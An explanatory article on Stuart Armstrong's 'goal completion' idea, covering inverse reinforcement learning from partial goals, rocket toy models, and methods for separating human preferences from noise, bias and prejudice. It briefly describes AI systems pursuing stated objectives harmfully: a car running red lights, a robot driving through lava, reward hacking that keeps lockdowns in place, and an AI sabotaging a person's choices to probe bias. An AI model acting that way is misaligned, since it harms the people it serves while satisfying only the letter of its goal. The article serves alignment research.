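# Stuart Armstrong's goal completion: inferring a full human goal from a partial or flawed one

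## Giving an AI part of a goal and letting it infer the rest

In goal completion, a designer gives an artificial intelligence (AI) part of a goal, and the AI infers the rest by observing how people behave. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician and philosopher according to his OECD profile, proposed the idea in early 2016 while at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His running index of posts, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015), dates the first three in the series: "Extending the stated objectives" on 13 January 2016, *Goal completion: the rocket equations* on 20 January and *Goal completion: algorithm ideas* on 25 January. The posts are short and exploratory. Armstrong sets up a toy problem, tries an algorithm on it, and leaves several difficulties for later.

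### The drive to the airport

The motivating example is a car whose AI is told only to get the passenger to the airport as fast as possible. Travel time is the stated objective, while following the traffic rules and keeping everyone on the road alive are unstated objectives. People usually care about these more than travel time, but leave them out because they are hard to define or because nobody thinks to mention them to a driver. Armstrong starts from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system which optimises some variables and ignores others will often push the ignored ones to extreme values. The car, for example, might run red lights because that gets it to the airport sooner.

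The problem isn't apparent in ordinary driving, because the unstated objectives either change along with the stated ones or hardly change at all. This can stop being true when the AI optimises harder or the environment is unfamiliar. Some of Armstrong's earlier ideas involved keeping the environment ordinary so that it would stay true. With goal completion, the AI would instead infer the unstated objectives and act on them directly.

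Language models acting as agents also have to infer the parts of a goal that a user leaves out. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, February 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the right response depended on something the user hadn't stated, such as a privacy boundary or a risk of catastrophic damage. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios.

### Rewards, features and demonstrations

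A reward function encodes a goal by scoring each state and action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions, from someone assumed to be pursuing a goal, and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

In *Algorithm ideas* Armstrong borrows, with one small change, a version of IRL that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004. A feature φᵢ is a measurable property of a state and action, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its weight wᵢ says how much the feature adds to the reward or subtracts from it. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up gives the reward:

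R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a)

To evaluate a whole policy π, add up the features the AI can expect to meet while following it, shrinking whatever happens t turns from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, π(sₜ))]

The expected reward is then w·μ(π). Two policies with the same μ earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so the algorithm doesn't need to determine w. It collects policies until some mixture of them reproduces the expert's μ, and then follows that mixture. The method fails when a feature is missing, because matching μ then no longer guarantees the same reward.

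### Two puzzles

In the first model, from *The rocket equations*, an AI flies a passenger along a line to a space station, choosing an acceleration between −3 and +3 each turn. The AI knows the physics and that it should come to rest at the station as soon as possible. It also has flawless human demonstrations, in which the pilots never accelerate harder than ±1. Nobody tells it that ±3 kills the passenger or that ±2 is uncomfortable. Dice in the windshield fly off if the rocket overshoots.

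The model has one variable for whether the passenger is alive and another for whether the dice are attached. Neither changes in the demonstrations, even though the passenger's death matters enormously and the dice don't matter at all. The model has no variable for discomfort, which appears only in the true reward function.

In the comments, Armstrong answers informally that the AI should look for actions that would serve the stated goal but that the pilots avoid. They avoid ±3, which the AI knows leads to the state "passenger dead", so that state probably carries a penalty. They also avoid ±2, which leads to no new state, so ±2 itself must carry a penalty. A commenter restated this in terms of optimisation, where a constraint "binds" if relaxing it would change the best plan. The penalty on hard acceleration binds, but a penalty for losing the dice would not, because the quickest flight doesn't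 overshoot anyway.

Pilots who loved their dice would fly the same way, so the AI has no evidence about whether to care about the dice. The pilots' flying also doesn't prove that they value the passenger's life, because a dislike of hard acceleration would explain why they avoid both ±2 and ±3. An AI that inferred only this dislike would behave well in this rocket but might behave terribly in one that could kill the passenger some other way.

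### When the AI knows every feature

The second model drops the passenger and dice variables. The rocket starts at rest, 36 squares from the station. Each turn it moves by its current velocity, and then the chosen acceleration changes that velocity. The true reward function subtracts 1 for each turn until the rocket docks, 10 for each acceleration of ±2 and 1,000 for each acceleration of ±3. Its four features are being docked, time passing, a ±2 acceleration and a ±3 acceleration. The human pilots accelerate by +1 for six turns and then by −1 for six more, docking in 12 turns for a total reward of −12.

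Suppose the AI knows all four features and has the weights on the first two, which together mean "dock fast". As Armstrong says, goal completion is then nearly trivial, because the AI can run ordinary IRL with the known weights held fixed. The partial goal can still help when there are few demonstrations, or when several reward functions fit them equally well. In Armstrong's example, a designer tells the AI that society has decided to value a life at $5.8 million. If people's behaviour then varies around that figure, the AI can treat the variation as noise instead of fitting it.

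The demonstrations still say little about the two missing weights. The rocket could have docked sooner by using some ±2s:

| Turns to dock | Fewest ±2 accelerations needed | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 31 |
| 10 | 3 | 40 |
| 9 | 5 | 59 |

Ignoring discounting, the pilots' refusal to take the ten-turn route shows that three ±2s are at least as bad as two extra turns, so each ±2 must be at least as bad as two-thirds of a turn. The true penalty is 10, but 1 or 500 would produce the same flight. The demonstrations likewise set a minimum penalty for ±3 but no maximum. An AI that has watched only these pilots cannot tell whether ±2 or ±3 is worse, let alone by how much. Armstrong suggests getting that information from another source, such as actuaries, who may already have worked out how injury trades off against death. The designer could write their ratio into the stated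 part of the goal.

### When a feature is missing

Armstrong then removes ±3 from the model and hides the ±2 feature from the AI, which leaves it with "docked" and "time passing". The best policy it can find for "dock fast" reaches the station in 9 turns, three fewer than the human flight, and therefore scores better on those two features. But the route in the post uses ±2 eight times, so its true cost is 9 + 80 = 89, compared with 12 for the human flight.

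No weights consistent with the partial goal produce the human flight, so the standard algorithm can't match it. Armstrong tries loosening the goal to let the AI consider the opposite weights, which reward every turn spent away from the station. The best policy under those weights is never to dock. With both policies in its collection, the algorithm can match the expert perfectly, but the match is worthless.

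"Time passing" adds up to 1/(1−γ) under every policy. "Docked" counts from the moment of docking, so it adds up to γ¹²/(1−γ) for the humans and γ⁹/(1−γ) for the fast policy. (The post uses 13 and 10 as the exponents, each one higher than its own rule for moving the rocket gives, but the ratio is the same.) The AI can match the humans' total by holding a lottery at the start, following the fast policy with probability γ³ and otherwise never docking. If γ is 0.9, the humans' "docked" total is 2.82 and the fast policy's is 3.87. The lottery picks the fast policy with probability 0.729, and 0.729 × 3.87 is 2.82. The lottery therefore matches the human pilots on every feature the AI knows about, but it gives the passenger a punishing ride about three times in four, and the rest of the time the passenger never arrives.

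More data would not help, because the AI lacks a feature that distinguishes gentle flying from rough flying. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that throws the rocket to a random starting position and velocity, so that the humans demonstrate what to do almost everywhere. Even then, a similar lottery matches the humans.

The AI has to guess the missing feature, and its guesses need to be constrained. With a separate feature for each of the model's 50,000 state-action pairs, it could reproduce the demonstrations exactly, but the resulting reward would be badly overfitted and could fail in any new situation. Armstrong therefore starts with a fairly short, structured set of candidates, which might come from a written list, a probability distribution over likely features or the output of a neural network. The AI scores each candidate by how well it distinguishes the humans' behaviour from the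 lottery's, adds the best one, reruns IRL, and repeats until its own behaviour is close enough to the humans'.

In the rocket world the structure is easy to find, because "accelerate by 2" means the same thing in every state. If the AI compares only actions, it finds that the humans mostly choose ±1 and the fast policy mostly chooses ±2. Adding the feature "uses ±2" solves the problem at once. If the AI tries "uses +2" first, the next policy speeds up gently but still brakes hard. The AI can then add "uses −2" to account for the remaining difference, and it reaches the right behaviour one round later.

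This approach depends mostly on the candidate list, and in 2016 Armstrong had no general source for one. Language models have since become an obvious source. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) built a system called ALGAE that uses nearly the same loop. It shows a language model the human demonstration beside the robot's current best plan and prompts it for the one feature that explains the difference. The model writes code to measure that feature, and IRL refits the weights. In small grid worlds with the goal moved to a new place, the learned rewards scored 0.99 or better, on a scale where 1 is the best possible trajectory. On a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, the scores ran from 0.66 to 0.90. A language model that guessed the features and weights without the loop usually did worse, though on keeping the cup away from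 a person it scored 0.67 to ALGAE's 0.66. In the simulations, ALGAE's test for when to stop used the true features, which a real robot would not have. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that the method works only where the language model's common sense matches what the person wants.

Other papers make the list differently. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model mark which details of the state are irrelevant. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), which applies the approach to language models themselves, has the practitioner choose a small set of named features.

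Armstrong had asked readers whether anyone had already solved the problem. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) formally defines the missing-feature version, which it calls "incomplete features". The closest relative of goal completion is probably inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which Liu, Xu and colleagues survey in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that ordinary IRL learns the reward, whereas this variant assumes the reward is available and learns the constraints the expert was respecting. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. The constraint "never use ±2" would fit the behavior of Armstrong's pilots perfectly, but it would be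 wrong, because ±2 is only undesirable and might be worth using in an emergency.

### Questions, warnings and emergencies

Armstrong adds three sources of information. The simplest is for the AI to check a candidate feature with a person before adopting it. The AI has most reason to do this when the weights could vary widely without changing the behaviour, because it then has more features than the evidence can support.

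In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) implemented a version of this on a real robot arm. They start from the premise that demonstrations cannot show whether someone is indifferent to a feature or just wasn't attending to it. If a feature varies a lot between demonstrations, the robot treats this as a possible sign of inattention, names the feature and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a normalised scale, while asking for demonstrations with no explanation lowered it by 0.018. Both effects are small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature. Variation would not have helped with the dice, because they stay put whether or not the pilot cares about them.

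Negative examples, of the "whatever you do, don't do this" kind, are harder to interpret than they look. Every good trajectory already implies many bad ones, namely everything the pilot could have done but didn't. People also don't warn against every bad action. An instructor won't warn a learner against trivial errors, such as driving at 79.99 km/h instead of 80, or against the worst imaginable ones, such as crashing into the White House and starting a nuclear war. Armstrong interprets a negative example as an action that someone is likely to choose and that is unusually harmful among the likely ones. The algorithm then looks for features that distinguish the human behaviour from the combined set of the lottery's actions and the forbidden actions. If the AI was already avoiding everything on the forbidden list, it has learned little from the warnings so far, though they may matter once it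 leaves its training environment.

Extreme examples are good decisions made under unusual pressure, and Armstrong thinks they may be even more useful. Suppose the rocket is carrying urgent medical supplies and the pilots use ±2 but still refuse ±3. The AI then knows that ±3 is worse. It could learn more by comparing emergencies in which each turn of delay carries a different penalty. As that penalty rises from 1, pilots with the true penalties keep to the gentle 12-turn route until it reaches 15, when saving two turns exactly offsets using ±2 three times. Above 15, they switch to the ten-turn route. An AI that knew the penalty for delay in each emergency and saw when the pilots switched could work out that the penalty for each ±2 is 10.

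*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) proved a general result of this kind. The human has a fixed, private reward covering things like courtesy to pedestrians, and each task adds a known reward, such as one for parallel parking. Watching one task can never identify the private part. If the AI can choose the tasks, it can vary the known reward and observe how the human responds, halving its uncertainty each time, so even high precision takes few demonstrations. If it has to take tasks as they come, it may not identify the private reward, but the number of serious mistakes it makes is limited. Both results assume that the human demonstrates optimal behaviour.

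### Copying, and what a stated goal is evidence of

A commenter on *The rocket equations* objected that an AI like this just apes people. Suppose human pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist before they move. Will the AI sit still for ten turns as well, out of a kind of superstition? Armstrong replied that telling noise from performance was the next step, once the copying worked. The commenter called that a very big problem. Armstrong agreed, but guessed that an AI which mistook some biases for values would squander much of its work without necessarily being a disaster, and conceded that this needed more analysis. (Imperfect demonstrators are the subject of his next post, from February 2016.)

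The objection is partly right. An AI that has recovered a reward function can plan from positions no pilot demonstrated, which pure copying can't do. But a checklist delay is a difference between what humans do and what the AI would do, and the algorithm is designed to explain such differences. If "waits ten turns" is among the candidates, the algorithm will add it to the inferred goal as readily as "uses ±2".

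Another commenter asked why the AI should use the stated goal at all. The true reward could include an unstated bonus of 2 per turn, which would turn "arrive quickly" into "take as long as you can". The AI could still copy the pilots, but the stated goal wouldn't help it. To use the stated goal, the AI needs some prior belief about how stated and true rewards are related. The commenter proposed treating the stated reward as a hint that is roughly right in the situations people had thought about. Armstrong agreed and hoped to build up to that approach.

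Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turned much the same proposal into mathematics the following year. They assume that a designer with true weights w\* picks the stated weights w̃ by imagining a training environment M̃ and choosing a reward that works well there:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)])

Here ξ is the trajectory a robot would follow in the training environment if it optimised w̃, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to infer which true weights could plausibly have led the designer to choose w̃. Any two reward functions that would have produced the same behaviour in training explain the designer's choice equally well.

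Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, which makes the bonus of 2 per turn unlikely. Someone who wanted a long flight would hardly write "dock fast", because it would fail in the situation they had in mind. The method also suggests a cautious reading of the rocket example. If the designer was picturing an engine capable only of ±1, then "dock fast" was a good instruction for that engine and carries no information about ±2. Inverse reward design needs no demonstrations, whereas Armstrong's algorithm holds the stated weights fixed and uses demonstrations to infer the rest.

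Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer writes a reward for reaching a target over dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava, which the designer had not considered. A robot that takes the written reward literally may drive straight through the lava, but one using inverse reward design treats the weight on lava as unknown, plans for the worst case, and goes round. It still mostly avoided lava when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw numbers per square, though it did much worse when the reward depended on a terrain classifier trained without any examples of lava.

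The same caution would make the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidate rewards, which is the missing-feature problem again. The experiments used a simulated designer, with one simple model of how designers make mistakes.

Follow-up work kept the central assumption for a while. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds directly on it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of finding one formula that works in all of them, and treats each reward as independent evidence about the same true reward.

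*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) drops the assumption that the stated reward works well in training. Its method keeps the stated reward and adds a learned correction, so it has the form of goal completion, but it learns from people's comparisons of pairs of trajectories instead of from demonstrations. One of the four test problems is a pandemic simulator whose stated reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns, so an AI optimising it keeps heavy restrictions in place even when infections are low. On all four problems, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative tested, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. However, a program generated the comparisons in these experiments from the true reward, with some random error, so they don't show how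 well the method works when people's judgements are skewed.

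## Telling preferences apart from noise, error, bias and prejudice

People make mistakes, and an AI that infers goals from their behaviour may learn the mistakes as if they were goals. Armstrong took up this problem in the *Goal completion* post of 18 February 2016, which returns to the rocket but gives it an unreliable engine and a fallible pilot. The post uses six categories:

| Category | Definition | Example |
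|---|---|---|
| Noise | The pilot selects an action but a different one is carried out | The pilot chooses −2 and the engine delivers −1 |
| Error | The pilot selects the wrong action | The pilot means to brake but chooses +1 |
| Bias | The pilot follows the wrong plan | The pilot flies as if the engine never fell short |
| Prejudice | A preference the pilot would not endorse if made aware of it | The pilot flies faster when Wagner is playing, without noticing |
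| Known prejudice | A prejudice the pilot is aware of but cannot correct | The pilot has noticed the Wagner habit and dislikes it, but still speeds up |
| Preference | "A preference is a preference" | The pilot wants to avoid ±2 |

Some of these definitions differ from the ordinary meanings of the words. Armstrong first looked for distinctions that an AI could detect, and planned to check later whether they matched the concepts people care about. He eventually wanted an algorithm that would reject something only if it was arguably not a preference.

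### Noise

In the new model, every acceleration has a 5% chance of being one unit weaker than the pilot chose, so that ±2 becomes ±1 and ±1 becomes 0. To allow for this, the station is now five squares wide. The AI watches a pilot hurry towards the station without using +2 and then brake with two −1s, when a single −2 would have been enough. The AI can tell that the pilot wants to dock quickly and dislikes +2. But the pilot may have braked gently on purpose or chosen −2 and got −1.

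Learning algorithms usually favour simpler explanations, and "does not mind −2" is simpler because it needs one feature fewer. Armstrong puts no number on this, but suppose it makes the odds 100 to 1 that the pilot doesn't mind. A pilot who minds −2 will choose −1, and the engine delivers it 95% of the time. A pilot who doesn't mind will choose −2, and the engine cuts it to −1 only 5% of the time. Either pilot would then need another −1, so the second −1 doesn't help tell them apart. The braking is therefore 19 times as likely if the pilot minds, so one flight lowers the odds that the pilot doesn't mind to about 5 to 1. After a second flight with the same braking, the odds are nearly 4 to 1 that the pilot does mind, and after a third they are almost 70 to 1.

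This supports Armstrong's remark that the AI gets better at separating preference from noise very quickly as the data grows. But the calculation assumes that a pilot who didn't mind −2 would always choose it. If such a pilot chose at random between the two ways of braking, each gentle braking would be only 1.9 times as likely under the other explanation, and the AI would need eight flights instead of two to switch to that explanation.

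Armstrong was more worried about the AI assuming that people want only a few simple things. He suggested not favouring simpler explanations, up to some reasonable size. If the odds started even, a single gentle braking would make them 19 to 1 that the pilot minds. But the AI should count only features that are relevant to the situation. Adding a fondness for sunlight to the three-feature explanation gives it a fourth feature without changing the predicted flight.

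### Error and overconfidence

In the next example, the rocket is moving at a speed where a pilot with a perfect engine should accelerate by +1 for three more turns and then brake. With 5% noise, the pilot should start braking immediately, because some of the braking may fail. Instead, the pilot accelerates by +1. Armstrong lists three explanations: the pilot doesn't want to dock, the pilot chose +1 by mistake, or the pilot is overconfident and ignoring the noise.

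The pilot's next turns help to distinguish a mistake from overconfidence. A pilot who made a mistake will try to undo it, probably by braking on the next turn. An overconfident pilot will keep following a plan that assumes a perfect engine, then manoeuvre back and forth near the station when the plan fails.

That last scramble could also reflect a taste for odd docking manoeuvres, and more flights would help distinguish this from overconfidence. On a 12-turn flight like the one in the earlier rocket model, all 12 accelerations come out as intended 54% of the time. On those flights, an overconfident pilot docks perfectly without scrambling, whereas a pilot who enjoys scrambling would do it anyway. Mistakes also tend to occur at unrelated moments, while a bias shows up whenever the same misjudgement matters.

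A commenter proposed a fourth explanation, that the pilot fully understands the noise and only mildly dislikes −2. Suppose an ordinary turn carries a penalty of 1 and a turn using −2 carries a penalty of 10. If the extra +1 saves a turn, it is worth the risk as long as the chance of needing a −2 later is below 1 in 9, or about 11%. If the penalty for a turn using −2 is only 4, the pilot should accept any risk below 1 in 3. So if the real risk were 25%, accelerating would be overconfident for a pilot with the penalty of 10 and sensible for one with the penalty of 4, and both would fly the same way.

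Armstrong's test applies only "if we assume the preferences are correct". Goal completion supplies some of those preferences. The AI has been told to dock quickly, so it can reasonably dismiss the idea that the pilot doesn't want to dock. But it still has to infer the penalty on −2, and the commenter's example shows that the diagnosis of overconfidence depends on that penalty.

When an AI knows the preferences, it can learn a good deal about biases. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 drivers in a grid world with known rewards. The drivers had different tendencies to notice or ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives per driver, the method recovered these tendencies well for ice and cones, but less accurately for parked cars. Hitting a parked car loses so much reward that even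 drivers inclined to overlook parked cars usually pay attention to them, which hides the bias.

Banerjee and colleagues also tried explaining one driver's habit of ignoring ice as a liking for ice. They added a bonus for ice to the known reward and used IRL to fit its size. The resulting policy was more erratic than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination. This is good evidence for Armstrong's idea that a bias and a preference can produce different behavior, at least when most of the reward is already fixed.

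Sometimes, however, no amount of watching someone's choices will reveal whether they are biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this for people who repeatedly choose between options and learn from the results. Suppose two slot machines pay out 80% and 40% of the time, and a gambler fails to notice half of all wins. To this gambler, the machines seem to pay out 40% and 20% of the time. An unbiased gambler with the same starting beliefs and way of choosing would have exactly the same pattern of play on machines that really did pay out at those rates. Someone who sees only the choices can't tell which gambler is biased. The AI in the rocket world has an advantage because it knows how often the engine falls short. An AI observing everyday life often wouldn't know what results people were getting.

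Armstrong also considers an overconfident pilot who has learned to compensate, for example by approaching very cautiously and then manoeuvring recklessly near the end, when mistakes are easier to fix. This pilot no longer follows the plan for a perfect engine, so the test for overconfidence doesn't detect the bias. The AI might instead infer that the pilot likes slow approaches and rough docking. Armstrong says only that this case needs more thought.

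### Two tests for prejudice

Armstrong considers prejudice the hardest category to separate from preference. His tests for it require the AI to act and observe how the pilot reacts.

One test is to describe the same fact in different words. In Armstrong's example of a bias, the pilot avoids accelerations of ±2 out of a mistaken fear that the rocket will fall apart. The AI could announce either "we have an acceleration of +2" or "we have the highest safe acceleration". If the pilot is happier with the second description, fear probably explains some of the reluctance.

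The two announcements aren't quite equivalent, because only the second tells the pilot that the acceleration is safe. A pilot who had reasonably assumed it was dangerous would also relax, but would have been misinformed rather than biased. A pilot who dislikes being pressed into the seat might accept the second wording out of deference to the AI, which would make a real preference look like a bias. And a phobia that no wording could change would be mistaken for a preference.

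People may also have no settled preference for the test to find. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up answers on the spot based on context, and that they interpret identical questions differently. They studied human ratings of the kind companies use to train language models, and found that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A pilot whose answer changes with the wording might also have no settled preference, and none of Armstrong's six categories covers that case.

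The other test uses the Wagner example, in which the pilot listens to opera while flying and unconsciously presses harder on the accelerator during "Ride of the Valkyries". While the pilot is planning the flight, the AI offers to reveal which music will be playing, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who really wanted to fly fast to Wagner would need to know this to plan properly, while one with an unconscious prejudice would see no point in knowing.

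This test can go wrong in both directions. A pilot might love flying fast to Wagner but never have thought to plan around it, or might not love it enough to pay for it. Armstrong's partial remedy is to describe the apparent prejudice to the pilot and ask whether they agree with it. If they do, the AI reclassifies it as a true preference that the pilot didn't know they had.

The opposite mistake, treating a bias as a preference, is harder to fix. A pilot who knows about the Wagner habit and hates it has a strong reason to want the playlist in advance, to avoid that recording. By paying for the information, this pilot would appear to have a true preference. Racism and sexism, Armstrong's obvious examples of prejudice, raise a further problem. An openly racist employer would want to know an applicant's race in advance and would endorse the preference when asked. Under Armstrong's definition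 it is then a preference, although most people would call it a prejudice.

Known prejudices can also produce behaviour that looks like two separate preferences. A pilot struggling with the Wagner habit appears to want never to hear Wagner while flying, and to want to fly faster whenever it plays, but neither is a real preference. The simplest solution would be to ask people to list the prejudices they want to lose, but they may forget some and misdescribe others. The pilot might blame opera in general when only Wagner has the effect. The AI could still use the list to decide what to check, in this case by comparing flights with different composers' music.

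Biechy and colleagues provide some theoretical support for intervening. In their model, the observer makes an option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. After enough failures, the observer can tell the two apart almost perfectly. But this intervention wouldn't identify the gambler who overlooks half of all wins, because both gamblers notice every loss. It also requires the AI to sabotage someone's choices, which is much more intrusive than offering them a playlist.

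### How much to keep

In January, Armstrong had suggested giving the AI a rough idea of how large and complex human preferences are, so that it would look for explanations of about that size. If the estimate is too large, the AI mistakes some biases for preferences, and if it is too small, the AI drops real preferences. He preferred to err on the large side. People would probably have warned the AI about their major biases, so the ones it mistook for preferences would be minor, whereas losing a preference that nobody had thought to mention could be very harmful.

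In February Armstrong argued that the trade-off disappears if the AI can tell the categories apart. The designer would estimate the combined size of preferences, prejudices and biases, and the algorithm would then sort them. He thought the combined size would be much easier to estimate than the size of the true preferences alone, which might vary more from person to person.

This works only as well as the sorting does. Suppose the AI finds 100 candidates, of which 60 are real preferences and 40 are biases or prejudices, and classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will discard 6 preferences and keep 4 biases or prejudices. That is much better than keeping all 40, so the February proposal is an improvement even with imperfect sorting. But the AI could save more of the preferences only by sorting more leniently, which would let in more biases, so there is still a trade-off, and it now depends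 on how strict the sorting is.

Sorting preferences from errors and biases is also partly circular, because the AI needs to know someone's preferences to identify the errors and biases it must remove to find those preferences. Interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the AI researcher Owain Evans gives the example of someone who promises to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Giving in could be a bias, or it could reflect how much they value living for the moment.

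Armstrong later concluded that "bias" covers too many different things for one definition. In *What are biases, anyway?* (2021), he classifies biases by the kind of mathematical object needed to describe them. Limited reasoning replaces part of the procedure for predicting consequences. Weakness of will changes the weights, so that short-term preferences count for more. Priming changes which parts of the decision process are most salient. Only some of these resemble the wrong plans in the 2016 definition, so an algorithm built to look for wrong plans might miss the rest.

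A prejudice has the same formal type as a preference, so an AI couldn't separate the two by their form. Even a preference that someone endorses can become a bias, according to the 2021 post, because people's preferences contradict each other and combining them into one reward function means sacrificing some. *Anchoring vs Taste*, from 2019, describes someone who values a chocolate at either £1 or £3. In one version the price depends on a movie, and in the other on whether the chocolate contains nuts. Armstrong's post needs an extra assumption about which influences count before it can call the first a bias and the second a preference. (The next section explains why assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.)

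### Learning biases and preferences together

An algorithm can try to infer preferences and biases at the same time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), two months before Armstrong's post. Their simulated people walk around a small town choosing where to eat, and discount a reward that is d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which makes a nearby treat disproportionately tempting. Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop and gives in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

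Beth's detour is a habit that compensates for a bias, like the cautious approach that Armstrong couldn't interpret. The paper's algorithm can interpret the detour correctly because it considers agents who foresee their own weakness. An algorithm that didn't model temptation might infer that she enjoys long walks. The paper's algorithm also considers agents with false beliefs, such as someone who doesn't know that a restaurant is closed. It infers which combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and randomness best explain the route.

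In one test, a simulated person ate at the donut shop twice and once took the long detour to eat at the café. The algorithm gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. When the model left out temptation, the algorithm inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% chose the café as the person's preference. With a margin of error of 7 points, this is close to an even split and only weakly supports the algorithm's inference. The test also compares the algorithm only with human intuition, which could be wrong too.

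Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to manage without a list of biases. They trained a neural network to imitate the demonstrator's planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour. As Rohin Shah explained on the podcast AXRP (2020), the planner is where the biases are. The demonstrators were simulated agents in grid worlds, including short-sighted ones, ones prone to temptation and an overconfident one that underestimated the chance of slipping sideways. The researchers scored each method by planning with the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned:

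| Method | Average over all demonstrators | Overconfident | Overconfident, with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the demonstrator is optimal | 67.0% | 87.5% | 7.0% |
| Assume the demonstrator is noisy but otherwise rational | 79.7% | 70.7% | 84.1% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 82.1% | 79.2% |
| Learn planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
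| Learn planner and rewards together, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the biases did better on average than either fixed assumption. For the overconfident demonstrators, it was only about as good as the better of the two assumptions, but it didn't require knowing in advance which one to make. The neural network was also an imprecise planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the overconfident demonstrator without noisy choices rose to 97.5%.

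The last row matters most for Armstrong's project. Without known rewards or an initial assumption that the demonstrator is fairly competent, the method learned almost nothing useful, even from 8,000 demonstrations. Armstrong's test for error relies on much the same assumption, because it looks for "a competent seeker of a particular goal" who occasionally does something random.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, have since come close to the maximum score on this benchmark for every type of demonstrator. Their method trains a network to map behaviour directly to reward, without a planner. In a separate test with a simulated robot arm, it could infer that an object should be moved to a target from demonstrations that only reached towards the target. But the method needs many examples of behaviour labelled with the true reward, and new behaviour has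 to come from the same distribution as those examples. Simulations provide the labels automatically, whereas using real people's behaviour would require someone to establish what they wanted first.

Another response is to keep several explanations open. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game in which they decide how much to contribute. A model might contribute little because it cares little about others' outcomes, plans poorly or discounts future benefits. The method estimates all of these together, so the estimated preferences reflect uncertainty about the cause. An AI that applied this approach to the pilot who made the extra +1 could treat both overconfidence and a mild dislike of −2 as possible explanations.

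Researchers have also begun to use data from people. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. Their method infers one reward function along with how far ahead people plan, which can change from moment to moment. On episodes held back from training, it predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard IRL method. The inferred planning depth also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that it captures something real about them. But the reward function was consistent with the one standard IRL found, so the improvement seems to come mostly from a better model of how people plan. Better predictions also don't establish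 that either reward function represents what the participants wanted.

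## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

### An agent with three possible goals

Imagine a simple agent, H, that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1). An outside observer controls a third button, X. H presses B(0) every turn until the observer presses X, and then switches to B(1). Another press of X switches it back. After a fixed number of turns, H shuts off. Armstrong used this example in October 2017, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, to ask what H wants. He gives three plausible answers:

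| What H wants | What pressing X does |
|---|---|
| To press B(0) as often as possible | Overrides H's preference, like coercive brain surgery |
| To press B(1) as often as possible | Frees H, as if from annoying social obligations |
| To press B(0) or B(1), depending on X | Changes which button gives H pleasure |

Even someone who has read H's whole program can't tell which of the three answers is right, because they all fit the same button presses. Some commenters objected that H is too simple to want anything. One compared it to a retractable pen, which also does different things depending on whether someone has pressed a button. Armstrong replied that many human values, like H, are swayed by influences that may or may not be relevant to what a person values. The pen comparison is a fair objection to H as a model of a person, but the general argument doesn't depend on H.

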